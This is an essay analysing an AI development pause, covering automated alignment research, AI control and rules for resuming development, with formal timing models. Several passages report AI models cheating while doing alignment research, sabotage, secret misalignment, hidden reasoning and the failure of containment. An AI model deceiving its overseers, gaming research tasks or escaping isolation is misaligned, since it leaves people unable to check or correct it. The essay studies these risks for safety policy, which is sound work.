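The hardest parts of alignment have no score that an AI agent could work to improve. A developer can measure how often a model lies in a test, but someone still has to judge whether the test would reveal lying by a superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are systematically bad at some judgements of this kind, so AI trained on human approval will learn to make the same mistakes. Everyone could then conclude from the research that a dangerous system was safe, even if no AI had tried to deceive them.

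Combining evidence is one such task. Suppose a developer starts out thinking that a new model has a 50% chance of being secretly misaligned. Ten research papers each find evidence that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is misaligned. If the papers are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to one. If all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, they may provide no more evidence than a single paper. In that case, the odds are only two to one, which leaves a 33% chance of misalignment.

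Human researchers share assumptions too, but AI systems doing research could make the problem worse. Thousands of copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots. Their errors may differ from human ones, so human reviewers would not know what to look for. Training on human approval also removes only the errors that reviewers notice. And a large AI workforce could produce so many papers that people would have to rush their reviews.

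Science usually corrects its errors as later experiments expose them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, until experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because the experiment that shows a superintelligence is misaligned could also be a catastrophe. A long pause would give researchers years to repeat one another's work and find errors that show up in weaker models, but it would help much less with errors that only a superintelligence would reveal.

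Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to train AI for such work. Developers could train it on similar tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over. Or they could break a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge, for example by having two AI systems debate and asking a person to settle the crucial point. The first approach requires checking whether the skill has carried over, which is hard for the same reason the original work is hard to grade. With the second, some of the smaller questions will still be difficult, and current methods cannot reliably recombine answers that depend on shared assumptions.

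### Whether useful models can be safe enough

Plan A depends on AI systems that are good enough to solve these problems and still safe enough to use. Scher and colleagues doubt that such systems will exist, because the first human-level systems might not be able to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. They concede that automating the research might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

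Developers could use such systems without trusting them completely, by keeping them in secure data centres, having other AI systems check their work and limiting what any one of them could do. Researchers call this approach AI control. It might make even a misaligned system useful for work that people can check, such as finding a flaw in a safety method or proving a mathematical result. A pause gives researchers time to improve control, so that developers could safely use more capable systems, and to find better ways to divide up hard questions, so that less capable systems could make progress on them. Both improvements make it more likely that some systems will be useful and safe enough.

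The evidence so far covers only part of the question. The two Anthropic experiments show that models can do useful alignment research while people catch at least some of their cheating. But Anthropic could find the cheating partly because it still tends to show up in Opus 4.8's written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models. The Hugging Face incident shows that isolation can fail even with current models. Most importantly, control is mainly a defence against sabotage, and people cannot use it to check whether an honest system has drawn the right conclusion about a question they cannot judge themselves.

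Errors could also build up from one generation of AI to the next. If each generation had a 95% chance of correctly aligning its successor, and the chances were independent, ten generations in a row would succeed about 60% of the time. At 99%, they would succeed about 90% of the time. A pause between generations would give researchers a chance to catch an error before the next system inherited it, which is a reason to prefer several shorter pauses to a single long one.

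Researchers could test AI's judgement now. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents research questions that scientists settled only after the agents' training data ends, so that people can check the agents' work against answers the agents haven't seen. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another, with AI's help, tries to find them. Good results would strengthen the case for letting AI do much of the research during a pause, but if the results were poor, a pause would have to rely much more on human thinking and last much longer.

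Until such results exist, the best-supported plan is to pause near the present level of capability and give safety researchers full access to the best existing models and plenty of compute. A year or two of this would probably reduce measurable misbehaviour. There is little evidence that it would justify trusting a superintelligence, so an agreement should allow for a much longer pause. The case for building stronger AI systems to do research during the pause depends on whether today's systems can do work that people find hard to grade, and nobody has yet shown that they can.

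## Deciding when to resume

An agreement that allows for a long pause also needs a rule for ending it, because the parties will probably disagree about when it is safe to resume. Without a rule, the pause may end by accident, such as when a government withdraws over an unrelated dispute or a covert project pushes everyone else to restart. It could also continue indefinitely without anyone deciding that it should.

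Officials who pause AI development until a planned date may keep postponing the restart. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. Whenever the planned date arrives, they feel that today is too soon. By then, new officials with their own reasons to wait may also have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, but he worries about an international body with broad discretion over timing, because a well-enforced global ban would leave no competitor to end the delay.

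### Four ending rules

| Rule | Who judges | What evidence counts | How to game it | How to block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Nobody | None | Stockpile chips and algorithms for the end date | Negotiate an extension |
| Scientific consensus | Researchers | Published work and a record of solved problems | Choose or fund the experts | Keep a minority of experts unconvinced |
| Safety case | A regulator | Tests and arguments about one system | Retry until the tests look good | Demand ever more proof |
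| Vote by governing states | Governments | Whatever they find persuasive | Trade votes for unrelated favours | Use a veto |

A fixed term is the simplest rule, and it prevents a pause from becoming permanent unless the parties keep renewing it. But the end date doesn't change with what researchers learn in the meantime. Bostrom modelled a developer that tests its system as safety work proceeds and decides after each result whether to launch. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cut the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where safety research progressed faster, testing shortened the wait by two years and raised the risk by 1.5 percentage points. In both cases the developer did better overall than with the best fixed date, but only because it acted on the results.

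The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably. It does not state how many scientists must agree. Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions, including an alignment field that has successfully solved problems for years, agreement that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single globally monitored project. They add that leaders could require progress on other problems, such as unemployment.

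Each extra condition makes the pause harder to end. If there were five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met within 20 years, the chance of meeting all five in that time would be only 33%. Reaching consensus among researchers could by itself take decades. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at everything. A much smaller minority could block a consensus. Researchers could also reach one too early if they all shared a mistaken assumption.

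A safety case is a documented argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear operators already have to write them. Requiring a safety case is an easier rule to apply, because nobody has to decide whether superintelligence in general is safe, but the evidence may be weak. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk passes five tests in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk does so 33% of the time. A developer could also submit several versions of a system. If it submits four, each with a 50% risk, at least one will pass a single test 94% of the time. Regulators would therefore need to see every attempt, including the failures.

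If governments vote on when to resume, the default again decides who prevails when they disagree. The United States or China alone could prolong the pause if both had to vote to end it, and could end it if both had to vote to renew it. Suppose each government independently judges a system correctly 80% of the time. If both must approve, they release 4% of unsafe systems and 64% of safe ones. If one approval is enough, they release 36% of unsafe systems and 96% of safe ones. Requiring both approvals is better when a mistaken release could be irreversible. But governments would also vote according to their interests, and one that expected to lose the resumed race could withhold its approval indefinitely.

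### The missing procedure in Plan A

Plan A's lack of a decision procedure is clearest in its scenario for 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators are content, but American ones want a ban, partly because nobody can fully test a model before release if it gains new abilities afterwards. The two presidents bargain, threaten each other and shout until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. In the scenario, countries generally ban a practice if most of them, weighted by bargaining power, think it unsafe.

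The critic who pointed out this gap in the AI Futures Project's plan adds that international agreements are supposed to replace such contests. The World Trade Organization, for example, has procedures for settling disputes so that the stronger country does not automatically win. Under Plan A, governments that could not agree would have no option between verbal protest and destroying each other's data centres. The critic doubts that the gap is an accident, because a rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

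A member of the team behind the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better proposal, and might work on one later. The team member thought research transparency and mutual deterrence would be a big improvement on the present even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute. The critic answered that governments would hesitate to sign such a deal. Radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to tell them that an AI project had become dangerous.

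*Introducing Plan A* may be right that its plan would be better than no deal, but that does not answer the critic's point about signing. It proposes that people give AI systems the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons once they are very certain that the systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040. The systems would then advise on when to build superintelligence, and under the plan people should wait until 2100 if that is the advice. Two governments that disagreed about whether the systems were aligned would have no agreed way to settle it, and this gap would matter most at the end of the pause.

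Drafters could solve much of the problem of deciding when to resume by combining the four rules. The pause would continue by default, with reviews on fixed dates. At each review, a developer could submit a safety case for one modest increase in capability. Scientists appointed by both governments would publish their assessment of the case, and both governments would have to approve the increase. Because each step would be small, a wrong approval would be less dangerous and a refusal would hold back less progress. A government could still use its veto in bad faith, but others could compare its decision with the published assessment.

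### What waiting costs

Waiting may do the most harm by delaying medical advances. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, and expects that an aligned superintelligence could eventually prevent most of them. The loss from a pause depends on how capable AI systems are when it begins. MIRI's proposed halt would rule out the more capable general systems that might speed up medical research most. Plan A calls for building many of these systems before its pause, and *Introducing Plan A* expresses hope for a cure for cancer by 2035.

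Lost growth also compounds. If better AI would add two percentage points to growth each year, a ten-year pause would leave the economy about 18% smaller than it would otherwise be. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and misuse of existing AI, some of which better AI might help prevent.

A long pause could also concentrate control over AI. Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce it could push the world toward totalitarianism, and that an exemption for national security would shift AI work to the military. A critic of Plan A worries about surveillance. Under the plan, at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would come with a guarantee that nobody keeps users' data, while up to 100 billion could run without one. The plan's author replied that it would still work if the guarantee covered a much larger share of compute, and that surveillance would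 probably be worse without a deal.

Political support may run out before the research is finished. Bostrom expects that if a pause starts too early and no catastrophe occurs, people will conclude that it was pointless and resist another when it is needed. Even if the chance of a major party losing interest were only 5% each year, a pause would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 21% chance of lasting thirty.

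### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom asks how long people alive today should wait to launch superintelligence if they want to live as long as possible. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

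The fuller model lets safety research reduce that chance over time. Let p be the risk of catastrophe today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m the yearly death rate before launch and n the rate afterwards. The risk after t years is p × e^(−rt), and the wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

(1/r) × ln[p(m + r) ÷ (m − n)].

If the result is negative, people should launch at once. Bostrom sets m at 1/40 and n at 1/1,400, which gives these waits:

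| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait before resuming is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. It is short when research is very fast, because the research soon removes most of the danger, and when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

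Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the wait. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's answer is to launch at once. That changes to waiting 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and back to launching at once if life after superintelligence is also twice as good.

Bostrom thinks developers should move quickly to a human-level system, and that the best time to pause is after they have built it but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself. In one scenario, he assumes that this research would cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. The risk would roughly halve in 1.3 years, and he would pause for that long if it started at 20% or 50%. The rates are guesses, and the advice assumes that developers can safely contain the system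 while they study it.

### One more year

Suppose the risk is 20% and another year of research would cut it to 18%. If people launch now, each person alive today has an 80% chance of surviving the launch. If they wait a year, each person still alive will have an 82% chance, so whether to wait depends on how many people die during that year.

Bostrom's m implies that 2.5% of people die each year. In that case, 97.5% × 82% = 79.95% survive both the year and the launch, so waiting is very slightly worse. But 2.5% is much too high. Bostrom gets it by spreading the risk of death evenly over people's remaining 40 years, but most people face a low risk that rises with age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, 81.4% survive, and waiting saves more than 100 million people on average.

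The correction lengthens the wait given by Bostrom's formula from eight months to ten years, assuming that about 0.85% of the people alive today die each year, a rate that allows for their ageing. So at least in this case, even someone who cares only about people alive today has reason to wait much longer than Bostrom's table suggests.

### Whether future generations count

Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who have not been born. Including them would make a catastrophe far worse but add much less to the harm of waiting, because extinction prevents future generations from existing and ordinary deaths do not. Waiting would still be risky, because something else could destroy humanity first. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares that danger with the risk from AI and concludes that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

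Bostrom's formula can make the same comparison if m is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes and n is zero. The table starts from a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year:

| What counts as the cost of waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people alive today, at Bostrom's rate | 8 months | 19% |
| Deaths of people alive today, at about the real rate | 10 years | 7% |
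| A 1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 8 years | 9% |
| A 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 29 years | 1% |

Counting future generations changes the best launch date even more if alignment is hard. If AI carries a 50% risk of catastrophe that falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's table is to launch at once. With the same AI risk, if all future generations count and other causes carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, the best wait is 170 years.

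Giving future people a little weight also makes the wait much longer. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader reran the model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the narrow view but thinks it deserves study as part of a broader one. He also noted that governments spend far more on today's citizens than on distant generations. Another commenter cited a survey in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. This is some evidence that the public gives future generations limited weight, but by the reader's calculation, even limited weight is enough to justify a much longer wait.

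Readers also questioned who would benefit, since most people would take the risk for little gain if only the rich received the new medicine. They added that people would lose less by waiting if researchers found ways to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees with this last point. In the scenario where he would wait 1.3 years at a 50% risk, he would wait 6.3 years if death rates had already fallen to the level he expects from superintelligence.

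In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's model ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. No institution could collect that consent today, and a vote by two governments would be a poor substitute. An agreement could come closer by requiring each member's legislature to approve the final step and by giving countries outside the council a vote on it. That would make the pause harder to end, but it would give the people who bear the risk more say in whether to take it.
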